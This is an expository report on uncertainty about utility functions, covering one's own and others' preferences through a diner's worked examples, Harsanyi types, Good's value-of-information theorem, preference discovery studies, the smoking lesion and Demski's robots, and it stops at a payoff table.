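# Not knowing one's own utility function and not knowing another agent's preferences

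## Two ways of not knowing a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what people, firms or machines want and how much risk they will take to get it. Most textbook problems assume that the agent knows its utility function and is uncertain only about the world.

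Real agents are often unsure about the utility function too. A diner may not know whether she will like a dish she has never eaten, and a seller rarely knows how much the buyer wants the house. Both kinds of ignorance have the same mathematical form, a probability distribution over candidate utility functions. The unknown *payoff parameter*, written θ, determines which candidate is the true one. An agent has *self-uncertainty* when it is unsure of its own θ and *uncertainty about another* when it is unsure of someone else's. Despite the shared notation, the two cases differ greatly in what counts as evidence, who has that evidence, and whether θ affects the agent's own payoff or only its forecast of what someone else will do.

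Both kinds differ from ordinary uncertainty about outcomes. If Ana does not know whether the stew on the menu contains chilli, she does not know what outcome her choice will have. If she knows that it does but has never eaten chilli, she does not know how much she will value that outcome. *Static Games with Incomplete Information* (Battigalli 2026) separates the two with one function from actions to outcomes and another from outcomes to utilities. Her choice depends only on the two functions combined, so either kind of ignorance can produce the same table of numbers. Ana would resolve them differently, since the waiter can tell her what is in the stew, but she probably has to eat some to find out whether she likes it. One could also include her enjoyment in the outcome ("a stew that Ana enjoys") and call everything uncertainty about outcomes. This is harmless for tastes in food, but less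 clearly so for someone who doubts whether the suffering of the animal in the stew matters, since a fuller description of the meal would not settle that.

### One dinner in three versions

Ana is eating alone and must choose between a spicy dish and a mild one. The mild dish is worth 1 to her. The spicy dish is worth 10 if she likes it and −6 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2, so she orders it. Suppose the waiter first offers her a free spoonful of the spicy dish. If she likes it, she orders it and gets 10; if she doesn't, she orders the mild one and gets 1. Tasting first therefore has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, compared with 2 for ordering without tasting. The difference, 3.5, is the spoonful's *value of information*, which is the expected gain from observing something before choosing.

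Change the story so that Ana knows her own tastes perfectly well. There are two restaurants, one mild and one spicy. A meal at the mild one is worth 1 to her and a meal at the spicy one 0, and she gains a further 4 if her friend Ben, whom she cannot reach, has picked the same place. Write q for the chance that Ben goes to the spicy restaurant. Going there gives her 4q, and going to the mild one gives her 1 + 4(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. She switches to the spicy restaurant once q exceeds 5/8. Ben's tastes matter a good deal to her here, but only because they help her to predict where he will be. If she caught sight of him through a restaurant window, she would have no further use for them. (With q at one half, that glimpse would be worth 1.5 to her: she would average 4.5 instead of 3.)

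In the last version, Ana orders for Ben, who is running late, and she cares only about his enjoyment. The numbers are the same as when she dined alone, but they now describe Ben's taste. She would again order spicy, 2 against 1, and gain 3.5 from learning the truth. The free spoonful doesn't help, because tasting it would teach her only about her own taste. Ben has the evidence, and she can get it only through what he says and does.

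How much she gets depends on the *likelihood*, the probability of an observation under each candidate utility function. Say she texts Ben to ask whether spicy is fine. If he would say yes when he likes spicy food and no when he doesn't, the question is worth the full 3.5. If he would also say yes half the time when he dislikes it, out of politeness, a yes raises the probability that he likes it from 1/2 to only 2/3, and the question is worth 1.75. If he would always say yes, the question is worth nothing. Ana therefore needs some estimate of how likely Ben is to say yes out of politeness before she can learn about his tastes from his reply.

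### Harsanyi's types

The meeting of Ana and Ben was easy to analyse because q was given. If Ben wants company as much as Ana does, where he goes will depend on where he expects her to go. That expectation depends on what he believes about her tastes and what he thinks she believes about his. If he also values the right food at 1 and company at 4, he would follow her to either restaurant whatever he liked to eat, so knowing his tastes alone would not tell her where to find him.

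The economist John Harsanyi thought this regress was why game theory had made so little progress on games whose players do not know each other's preferences. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967), the first part of a three-part paper, he called one player's belief about another's payoff function a first-order expectation. A belief about the other's first-order expectation was a second-order expectation, and so on without end. He replaced the original game with one that starts with a lottery, which assigns each player a *type* from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only her own type, and then everyone chooses.

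A type is everything a player privately knows, including her beliefs as well as facts about payoffs. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes it as her "tastes and thoughts". The infinite list of expectations becomes unnecessary, because anyone who knows the joint distribution can work out what each type of each player would believe, to any order. This approach requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that each player's beliefs could have come from conditioning one common distribution on that player's own type. Harsanyi left inconsistent beliefs to the last part of the paper.

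His scheme does not treat self-ignorance as a special case. He listed three sources of incomplete information. Players may not know the function that links strategies to physical outcomes, "their own or some other players' utility functions", or which strategies are available. He then reduced all three to ignorance of payoff functions. An outcome function and a utility function combine into a payoff function, and a strategy that a player lacks is equivalent to one she has but would never use because its payoff is so low.

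The more interesting step comes next. Harsanyi sorted the unknown parameters of each player's payoff function by who knows them. Some of them nobody knows, and he eliminated these by taking expected values under the player's own beliefs. Each of the others is known to some player, who need not be the player whose payoff it affects. Those parameters stay in the model as parts of the types, so that in its standard form player i's payoff is

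$$x_i = V_i(s_1,\dots,s_n;\,c_1,\dots,c_n),$$

where the s's are strategies and the c's are the types of *all* the players. It follows that a player always knows her own type and may still not know her own payoff function, because part of it may sit in somebody else's type. Endriss (2024), in *Bayesian Games*, makes the same allowance in a textbook definition, with the example of an auction in which the utility of winning depends on how much rival bidders know.

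Yet when Harsanyi explained the regress, he assumed that each player knows his own payoff function, because otherwise the sequences of expectations would be even more complicated. Many later modellers have kept this simplification. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, calls it the "known-own payoff case", in which a player's payoffs depend only on her own type.

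Besides simplicity, there are two reasons to assume *known own payoffs*. First, anything nobody knows can be averaged out, as in Harsanyi's elimination step, so in a game played once the modeller loses nothing by treating the average as the player's known payoff. Second, if Ana's payoff in a repeated game depends on Ben's type, she learns something about his type from every payoff she receives. To prevent this, as Pęski notes, theorists have often made the strange assumption that players do not observe their payoffs until the end of an infinitely long game. Even so, the assumption of known own payoffs is far from universal, and the early literature on repeated games without discounting typically allowed payoffs to depend on opponents' types.

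*Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (Salomon and Forges, 2015) equates "private values" with every player privately knowing his own payoffs. This report separates the two ideas. From here on, an agent's values are private when no other agent has information about what an outcome is worth to her. Ana's values at her solitary dinner are private, since nobody else knows whether she will like the dish. She doesn't know either, so she does not know her own payoffs.

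Harsanyi's lottery can seem to involve self-uncertainty when it doesn't. If Nature draws Ana's type after the game has begun, Ana briefly does not know what she likes. Harsanyi called this implication unrealistic. He credited Reinhard Selten, a fellow game theorist, with a variant in which each possible type is a separate player who knows his own attributes from the start. Battigalli treats the opening draw as a metaphor and denies that anyone starts out ignorant and then learns her type. So when a modeller computes a player's expected payoff "before she learns her type", the player need not ever have been unsure of her own values.

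### When self-uncertainty makes no difference

Harsanyi's elimination step works for a single chooser as well. Let p(θ) be the probability that Ana gives to candidate θ, and let u_θ(a) be the utility of act a under that candidate. The expected utility of the act is

$$\bar{u}(a) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u_\theta(a).$$

If Ana can observe nothing before choosing that would change p(θ), she ranks her acts exactly as she would if she were certain that her utility function was ū. Without the spoonful, no observer could tell her apart from a woman who is sure that the spicy dish is worth 2. The same is true for gambles between dishes, as long as the chance of getting each dish does not depend on θ.

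If Ana can again taste a spoonful before ordering, she is no longer equivalent to the woman who is sure of her 2, because tasting gains Ana 3.5 and the other woman nothing. Averaging still works if it is applied to whole plans, so that "taste, then order accordingly" has an averaged utility of 5.5. But the averaged function then ranks plans, and a fixed ranking of the dishes is no longer enough. So for a single chooser, having a distribution over her own utility functions, rather than one averaged function, matters only if evidence may reach her before she has to commit.

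Averaging goes wrong as soon as the unknown utility function belongs to someone whose behaviour Ana has to predict. In the two-restaurant example, suppose Ben goes where he likes the food. As in the solitary dinner, mild food is worth 1 to him, and spicy food is worth 10 or −6 with equal chance. Spicy food is worth 2 on average, so a Ben with the averaged utility function would certainly go to the spicy restaurant, but the real Ben goes there only half the time. If Ana planned around the averaged Ben, she would choose the spicy restaurant and expect 4. She would actually average 2 there, when the mild restaurant would have given her 3. She has to work out what Ben would do under each possible utility function and then average over his actions.

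### A common unit for the candidates

The averaged function also has a weakness, because preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every number, or doubling every number, gives a function that still represents the same preferences. This freedom is harmless for one known utility function but causes problems when several are averaged.

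In the candidate where Ana dislikes spicy food, spicy has a utility of −6 and mild has a utility of 1. Adding 100 to both raises each dish's average by 50, so her choice stays the same. Doubling the original utilities gives −12 and 2. The candidate still represents the same preferences on its own, but the averages are now −1 for spicy and 1.5 for mild, so Ana orders the mild dish. Boutilier (2003), writing about software that must act on a user's uncertain preferences, called this kind of average "expected expected utility" and pointed out that decisions based on it are sensitive to how each utility function is represented.

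An obvious repair is to put all candidates on one scale, for instance by giving each one's worst dish 0 and its best dish 1. Ana's two candidates then cancel exactly, and she is indifferent. But this makes her choice depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose the menu gains a third dish, worth 1 to her if she likes spicy food and −13 if she does not. She would never order it over the other two, but it doubles the range of the second candidate. That halves the weight of that candidate's dislike of the spicy dish, so she now prefers to order spicy. Other normalisations have other side effects, and none of them follows from the preferences alone.

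A further fact about how the candidates compare can fix the unit. Ana's case has such a fact, or something close to one, because both candidates concern one person's enjoyment of a meal. She gains 9 by choosing spicy over mild if she likes it and loses 7 if she does not, so she should be willing to order it whenever the chance of liking it is above 7/16. Her willingness to take the risk above that chance but not below it expresses the exchange rate between the two candidates. Someone torn between two moral theories has no comparable experience to draw on. Philosophers call the problem of putting two such theories on one scale *intertheoretic* comparison, as distinct from the *interpersonal* comparison of one person's gains with another's.

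The comparisons Ana needs depend on why she wants to know Ben's utility function. To predict where he will eat, she needs neither an intertheoretic nor an interpersonal comparison, because multiplying all his utilities by ten would not change which restaurant he chooses. To order for him without knowing whether he likes spicy food, she must compare his utilities if he does with his utilities if he doesn't. This has the form of an intertheoretic comparison even though it concerns another person. If she also gave weight to her own enjoyment, she would need an interpersonal comparison as well.

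### What a free observation is worth

That the spoonful helped Ana is an instance of a general result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces forerunners in Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Let the hypotheses be the candidate values of θ, and let the observation have possible results e. Then

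$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(e\mid\theta)\,u_\theta(a)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_a \sum_e \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(e\mid\theta)\,u_\theta(a).$$

On the left, Ana picks the best act for each result, while on the right she must pick one act for all results. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she observes, so information has positive value exactly when it might change her decision. The observation depends on the unknown values only through the likelihood p(e | θ), which is why the question to an unfailingly polite Ben had no value.

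The theorem rests on conditions that are easy to overlook when the thing to be learned is a preference. The observation has to be free, though in practice it is enough that Ana gives up less than the observation is worth, which is 3.5 for her spoonful. She must also expect to update her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, and then to choose the best act under the updated probabilities. And the result must not change what the acts are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* illustrates the last condition with a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography for the suspense. Learning the villain's name in advance is free and informative, but it removes the suspense. Tasting can violate the same condition if the spoonful numbs Ana's tongue for the mild dish, or if she slowly acquires a taste for chilli by trying it, in which case she is no longer learning a fixed θ.

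Another counterexample involves a second agent, a reliable predictor who has put money in one of two boxes according to her forecast of whether you would look out of the window before choosing. Outside you see only the weather, but you can infer from having looked what she probably predicted. You then switch from a box with an expected payoff of $1 to one with an expected payoff of $0.50, at least if you follow causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their causal effects. The set-up is contrived, but it illustrates a real limit of Good's inequality, which does not guarantee that looking is worthwhile when another agent's behaviour depends on whether you will look.

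The remaining condition is that the agent's beliefs and desires be precise. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. If Ana could not settle on an exchange rate between her two candidates, she would seem to be such an agent. If so, she would lack both a clear ranking of the dishes and the guarantee that a free taste is worth having.

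### Three questions

The versions of the dinner differ in whose parameter is unknown, who has evidence about it, and whose payoff depends on it. The same three distinctions apply to any case in which someone does not know a utility function.

| | Whose parameter is unknown? | Who holds evidence about it? | Whose payoff does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana orders for herself | Ana's | Ana, once she tastes | Ana's |
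| Ana tries to meet Ben | Ben's | Ben | Ben's; for Ana it affects only her forecast |
| Ana orders for Ben | Ben's | Ben | Ben's, and through him Ana's |

Other combinations are possible. When values are interdependent, a bidder at an auction is unsure what the prize is worth to her, and her rivals hold part of the evidence. In an assistance game, a machine is in the same position as Ana ordering for Ben, because its payoff is a human's and it does not know the parameter. The answers can also change as a case unfolds. If Ben has never eaten chilli, asking him won't help Ana until he has tasted the spoonful.

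## A consumer learning her own tastes

The spoonful that helped Ana at her solitary dinner was free, but more often she would have to order the whole dish and risk a bad meal to find out whether she likes it. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of consumer choice for this situation, which they called *adaptive utility*. Their consumer has a probability distribution over her own payoff parameter θ. After a purchase, she compares her satisfaction with what she expected and revises the distribution by Bayes' rule. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe this as parametric inference and contrast it with their own model, in which a person refines her values by reflection.

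### Eating as an investment

Suppose Ana will eat at the same restaurant tonight and tomorrow, and nobody offers her a spoonful. The mild dish is still worth 1, and the spicy one 10 if she likes it and −6 if she doesn't. But she now puts the chance of liking it at only 0.4. The spicy dish's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−6) = 0.4, so for a single dinner she would order the mild dish.

Ordering mild on both nights gives her 2. If she orders spicy tonight, she expects 0.4 from the meal and will know her taste tomorrow. She will then order spicy again with probability 0.4 and mild with probability 0.6, so she expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 tomorrow and 5 over the two nights. Choosing the dish that looks worse loses her 0.6 tonight but gains her 3.6 on average tomorrow. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, treat such exploratory consumption as an investment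 in information.

More generally, let p be the chance that she likes the dish and δ the weight she gives to tomorrow. Trying it costs her 7 − 16p tonight and gains her 9p tomorrow, so she should try it when

$$9\delta p > 7-16p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{7}{16+9\delta}.$$

If she ignores tomorrow (δ = 0), the threshold is 7/16, or about 44%, the same as for a single dinner. If she cares about both nights equally, it falls to 28%. At any probability between these two thresholds, the two kinds of diner will order different dishes even though they have the same beliefs about their tastes.

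One dinner may not show Ana whether she is a chilli lover, because the cooking varies from night to night. The values 10 and −6 are then averages. If a spicy dinner pleases her four times in five when she is a chilli lover and one time in five when she isn't, a pleasing dinner raises the probability that she is one from 0.4 to 8/11, and a disappointing dinner lowers it to 1/7. She would order the dish again only after a pleasing dinner. Trying it is now worth 3.44 over the two nights, which is less than the 5 when one dinner is conclusive but more than the 2 from not trying it. Some people may still be reluctant to try it. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) introduces the term "trial aversion" for an attitude similar to risk aversion.

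### Keeping both dishes on the menu

Ana's uncertainty about her own tastes can affect her choices before she eats anything. Suppose she must book a restaurant today for tomorrow's dinner, and a friend will bring her some of the spicy dish at lunch tomorrow, so she will know what she likes by dinner. A restaurant that serves only the mild dish is worth 1 to her, one that serves only the spicy dish is worth 0.4, and one that serves both is worth 4.6. If she already knew her taste, the longer menu would be worth no more than the better of the two short ones.

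The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1964 that people who are unsure of their future preferences have a reason to keep several options open, and that a theory of planning should therefore rank sets of opportunities. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when such a ranking can be explained by uncertainty about future tastes. He required a menu to be at least as good as any part of it, while allowing the union of two menus to be strictly better than either. He also required that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. With finitely many options, a ranking that meets these conditions can be written as

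$$V(A)=\sum_s p(s)\,\max_{a\in A}u_s(a),$$

where A is a menu, s is one of the tastes the agent might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability and u_s is the utility function that goes with it.

We can't infer from the formula how likely Ana thinks she is to like chilli, because p(s) and u_s appear in it only as a product. Doubling the probability of a taste and halving all the utilities under it leaves every menu's value unchanged, as these two descriptions of Ana illustrate.

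| | If she likes chilli | If she dislikes chilli |
|---|---|---|
| First description | probability 0.4; spicy 10, mild 1 | probability 0.6; spicy −6, mild 1 |
| Second description | probability 0.8; spicy 5, mild 0.5 | probability 0.2; spicy −18, mild 3 |

Both descriptions give 1 for the mild menu, 0.4 for the spicy menu and 4.6 for the menu with both. Ana would choose the same restaurant whether she thinks it fairly unlikely that she will love chilli or very likely that she will like it moderately. One could rule out the second description by assuming that she will enjoy mild food equally however much she turns out to like chilli. That assumption is plausible for dinner, but her choice of restaurant is not evidence for it.

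Kreps's result does not determine even the list of possible tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) largely solved that problem by supposing that Ana also ranks menus of lotteries over dishes. Her ranking then determines an essentially unique set of future preferences. The paper also allows her to prefer a shorter menu in some contingencies, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts.

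The probabilities are harder to recover. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that the existing representations cannot distinguish tastes from beliefs, and proposes letting the ranking of menus depend on outside information. David Ahn and Todd Sarver combine the ranking of menus with the agent's later choices from them. If Ana orders the spicy dish on 40% of comparable evenings, only the first description fits her. This inference requires that she correctly anticipated her later choices. Ahn and Sarver also characterise an agent who completely overlooks some of her future tastes.

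### Other ways to find out

Kreps's formula doesn't represent how Ana learns her taste after booking and before ordering. Tasting is the most direct way, but there are others.

Suppose Ana's friend Clara has eaten at the restaurant, and they agree on four dishes in five. If Clara liked the spicy dish, the chance that Ana will like it rises from 0.4 to 8/11, and if Clara disliked it, the chance falls to 1/7. These figures are the same as for the dinner that pleases a chilli lover four times in five, because the likelihoods are the same. Before Ana's first dinner, Clara's opinion is worth 2.04, compared with 3.6 for a conclusive spoonful, and Ana can get it without ordering anything. Its value depends on how similar their tastes are, not on how enthusiastic Clara is. The opinion of a stranger whose tastes are unrelated to Ana's would give her no information about θ.

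Ana can also consult her memory. Say she has eaten four other hot dishes and enjoyed three. If she initially considered every possible rate of enjoying hot dishes equally likely, she should now put the chance of enjoying the next one at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two in three, and order it at once. This works only if the new dish is similar enough to the other four. She may also have enjoyed the company rather than the food, or her tastes may have changed.

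Imagining the meal gives an ideal Bayesian no new evidence, because she builds the imagined meal from what she already believes. It can still help real people, who don't consider everything they know at once. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites mixed evidence on how well people predict what they will enjoy. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell found people fairly good at predicting their enjoyment of familiar and immediate experiences, while Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert reviewed extensive evidence of systematic errors in forecasts of happiness. Imagination is therefore probably least reliable for unfamiliar things, where Ana would most need it.

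The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that none of these substitutes work for some experiences. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. Eating a durian, a fruit said to taste like nothing else, is epistemically transformative. Having a first child may be both. On Paul's view, someone who has never had such an experience cannot assign a value to what it would be like for her, so she cannot choose by comparing expected utilities in the usual way. Testimony cannot supply that value, because it reports what the experience was like for someone else.

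A Bayesian can reply that Ana only needed probabilities for how much she would enjoy the dish, not knowledge of how it would taste. Her record with similar food and Clara's verdict are both evidence of that. The less she knows, the more widely she should spread her probabilities, but she can still average over them. This seems a good answer in the case of the durian, but it requires Ana to have given some weight from the start to tastes close to her true one, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Delaney and colleagues (2018) make this an explicit assumption in an earlier version of their paper. An experience that shows her a kind of value she had never conceived of would violate it.

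The reply is weaker for parenthood, because having a child may change what Ana values. If it does, even a perfect forecast of her later utility function would not settle whether she should choose by that one or by her current one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. To do this, Ana would need both the weights and a common unit for comparing those selves' utilities, and her present preferences alone don't determine either.

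### What never gets tasted

A patient diner will try some dishes that look unattractive. If Ana dined at the restaurant every night forever and gave each dinner nine-tenths of the weight of the one before, her future dinners together would weigh nine times as much as tonight's. She would then try the spicy dish if its chance of pleasing her exceeded 7/97, about 7%. If the chance were lower, she would never order it, and so would never learn whether she likes it.

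Kevin Cooke's 2017 model of preference discovery also concerns an agent who must learn her tastes from experience. Delaney and colleagues place it among several theories that concentrate on how people experiment and update their beliefs. They say each of these theories either makes learning effectively costless, so that the agent learns everything, or barely addresses whether learning is ever complete. Their own theory, set out in the 2018 version, addresses whether learning is complete. To learn her taste for a fruit, their consumer must eat at least a "nibble", a minimum amount that takes money she could have spent on something else. Without the minimum, she could learn from vanishingly small purchases at almost no cost.

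She will buy a nibble of an unattractive fruit only if the discounted gain from knowing her taste exceeds what she gives up now. The theory therefore predicts that people learn less if they are impatient, poor, risk-averse or near the end of their lives, and that they learn less about goods that are rare, expensive or unappealing at first. It also suggests that she will grow more pessimistic about untried goods, because she tries fruits that look better than they are and corrects her mistake, but may never try those that look worse than they are.

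Delaney and colleagues tested these ideas in February 2018 with 646 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played 10 or 20 rounds, with 3 or 6 units of income to spend in each on ten fictional fruits and "bread". Bread was always available and was worth 65 points. Each fruit appeared in a quarter or half of the rounds, and its true value, fixed for each participant, lay between 50 and 80. At first participants saw only a guess, which could be off by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Participants earned an average of $4.80 for their points, plus a 50-cent fee.

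Most participants learned a lot but stopped early. Only 15.9% of those with 10 rounds tried every good, compared with 50.2% of those with 20. Participants lose nothing by skipping fruits that are worse than bread, so a better measure is whether they tried every fruit that was better than bread. By the end, 25.9% of the 10-round group and 57.9% of the 20-round group had done so. Participants' beliefs also became pessimistic, as predicted. Their average error was close to zero in the first round, but by the last round they undervalued the goods by an average of 2.9 points in the 10-round game and 2.0 in the 20-round game.

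Participants did not always experiment carefully. In 21% of choices, they bought a good they had already tried when they knew that another one on offer was worth more. Those with 10 rounds also tried more of the available goods in the first round than those with 20, although people with more rounds ahead of them have more to gain from learning early. The experimenters assigned the values and the software revealed them, so the experiment shows how much people explore when there is a fixed value to find, but not whether their real tastes are fixed.

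*Do I Really Want to Buy This?* (Klein, Walsh and Zhang, 2025) uses clickstream data from a large Central Asian online platform to study how much shoppers learn about their own preferences while looking for a smartphone. Shoppers are also learning facts about the phones, so the analysis has to separate the two kinds of learning.

### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

Ana might dislike her first three curries and enjoy the fourth. Perhaps she liked chilli all along and the first three were badly cooked, or perhaps eating them changed her tastes. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish preference discovery from acquired taste. They also distinguish both from habit formation, which can alter a person's motivation without necessarily changing her preferences.

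Ana's orders alone may not show whether she is discovering a taste or acquiring one. In the two-dinner example, suppose instead that nobody likes chilli at first, but a single plate turns 40% of people into chilli lovers. Suppose also that the first plate is worth 0.4 to everyone because it is novel. Ana would then order the spicy dish tonight and order it again tomorrow with probability 0.4, exactly as she did when she was discovering a taste she already had.

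Suppose Ana learns beforehand, from a forecast she trusts, that she is one of the 40%. Her choice on her last night in town would then distinguish the two cases. If she already has the taste, the first plate is worth 10, and she would order it. If she acquires the taste only by eating the first plate, that plate is still worth only 0.4, so she would choose the mild dish.

Reports of enjoyment can also help if people keep eating the dish whether or not they like it. If their tastes are fixed, the group's average enjoyment should stay about the same from one serving to the next, while each person learns whether she likes the dish more or less than average. A rising average suggests that people are acquiring the taste, but a flat one is harder to interpret because boredom could hide the change. The test fails in ordinary purchase data because people who dislike the dish stop buying it, which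 raises average enjoyment among the remaining buyers even if no one's tastes change.

### What early choices seem to reveal

Economists commonly infer what people like from what they choose. Suppose a hundred diners are in Ana's position, each with a 40% chance of liking the spicy dish, and forty of them do like it. On the first night all hundred order it. An observer who assumes settled tastes concludes that they all prefer it to the mild dish. In fact sixty don't, and all hundred expected to enjoy it less. On the second night sixty switch to mild, and the observer has to conclude that they are inconsistent or that they like variety. If he pools the two nights, 70% of the orders are for the spicy dish, and he overestimates its popularity by thirty percentage points. An assistant that infers what a person wants from her choices can make the same mistakes.

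Discarding the early choices removes people's experiments from the data but does not correct for the dishes they never tried. In the laboratory study, 36.1% of participants with the higher income tried every good, compared with 27.0% of those with the lower income. The experimenters had drawn the values for both groups from the same range, so differences in taste do not explain the gap. An observer who saw only the purchases might conclude that poorer people prefer familiar food.

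Steady choices do not show that learning is complete, either. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences. In their experiment, 86% of participants in the longer game bought nothing new in the last three rounds, although 42% had still not tried every fruit that was better than bread.

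## Robots that can learn their values only from their own actions

Ana learned whether she liked chilli by eating it. Ordering the dish taught her nothing about her tastes, because she based the order on what she already believed about them. But a utility function can also steer an agent's choices without the agent knowing what that function is. The agent's actions are then evidence of what it values, and it may have a motive to avoid an action that would be bad news about its values.

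### The smoking lesion

The *smoking lesion* is the standard example of an act that is evidence of harm but does not cause it. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Half of all people have the lesion, and only they feel the craving and get cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Susan does not know whether she has the lesion. She would gain 10 units of utility from smoking and lose 100 from cancer.

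*Evidential decision theory* values an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent performs the act. An act can therefore have a high value because it is a sign of something good, even if it doesn't cause it. Since 80% of smokers have the lesion, smoking is worth 10 − 80 = −70 to Susan on this theory. Abstaining is worth −20, so she should abstain.

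*Causal decision theory* uses the probabilities outcomes would have if the agent performed the act. Anything the act cannot influence, such as whether Susan has the lesion, keeps the same probability whatever she does. Smoking is then worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, so she should smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarizes the theory's motivation as the idea that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

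### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory does not really tell Susan to abstain. The lesion can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she can observe those before she chooses. If she feels the craving, she already knows that she has the lesion. Cancer is then certain whether or not she smokes, and smoking is worth −90 against −100 for abstaining. If she feels no craving, smoking is worth 10 against 0. In either case her act tells her nothing about the lesion that her craving has not already told her:

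$$P(\text{lesion}\mid\text{craving, smoking})=P(\text{lesion}\mid\text{craving}).$$

Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the inner sensation that Susan is supposed to notice. It assumes that she knows her own beliefs and desires and chooses on the basis of them. David Lewis objected in 1981 that some agents don't meet these conditions and that a theory of rational choice should still give them the right advice. Paul Horwich added that Susan might know what she wants without knowing how her wants produce her choices. Her choice could then still be informative. Eells replied with a version in which she keeps revising her beliefs as she deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that this version does not make the two theories agree in every case, and that where evidential theory gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong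 reason.

Huttegger offers a more recent and deliberately modest defence in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. He argues that on an adequate account of deliberation, introspection can break the correlation. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone predicting the agent's choice knows more about how she decides than she does. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses another exception, which Bas van Fraassen proposed. Two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other, and each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose. If their tendencies to slip are correlated, what one prisoner ends up doing is evidence about the other, and that evidence isn't redundant however well he knows his own beliefs and desires.

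### Can a rational agent be unsure what she prefers?

Lewis's objection matters more if rational people, and not only muddled ones, can be unsure of their own desires. There is a fairly simple argument that they can. Suppose that over ten years Ana goes from clearly preferring life in the city to clearly preferring life by the sea, and that the change from one day to the next is always too small for her to notice. If she were always certain of her current preference, she would have to switch overnight from certainty that she prefers the city to certainty that she prefers the sea, although she could detect no difference between the two days. It would be more reasonable for her confidence to shift gradually, which would leave her unsure somewhere in the middle.

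*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) adapts an argument of this kind from Timothy Williamson's case against the idea that people can always know their own mental states. The argument establishes less than the smoking lesion requires. Ana is unsure only around the time her preference reverses, when she is nearly indifferent between the two places and a mistake would do her little harm. Someone could accept the argument and still hold that people always know their strong preferences.

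*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives examples of larger errors. Some people believe that they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. Their surprise suggests that they had misjudged something about their own motives, even if one could call this weakness of will instead of ignorance. Isaacs and Levinstein also point out that someone in a sudden crisis may be unable to tell what she wants.

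Economists often treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* notes that people can be unsure of their preferences even on this view, because they don't always know what they would choose. The paper gives the example of Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child. She should not simply act on the preference she thinks she probably has. If she is 60% confident that she mildly wants another child and 40% confident that she strongly wants not to have one, the less likely preference may matter more to her decision.

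### Demski's robots

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski (2017) points out another problem with the usual smoking lesion example. People who follow evidential decision theory don't smoke in this situation, whether or not they have the lesion. Among them, smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated, so they would have no reason to abstain. Demski repairs the example by describing agents who use their utility functions without knowing what those functions are.

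Each agent is a robot with two modules. One holds the robot's beliefs about the world, and the other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to choose an act. The belief module cannot access the utility function or observe the other module at work, so the robot has no "tickle", or inner sign of its values, to notice. It can learn about its values only from what it does.

A factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. *Smoke-lovers* gain 10 utility from smoking, while the others lose 1 because of the expense. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and spares all the others. The robots know all this but have not seen the list. The choosing module needs a utility for every combination of type, smoking and destruction, including combinations that never occur.

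| | The hunter destroys the robot | The hunter spares the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

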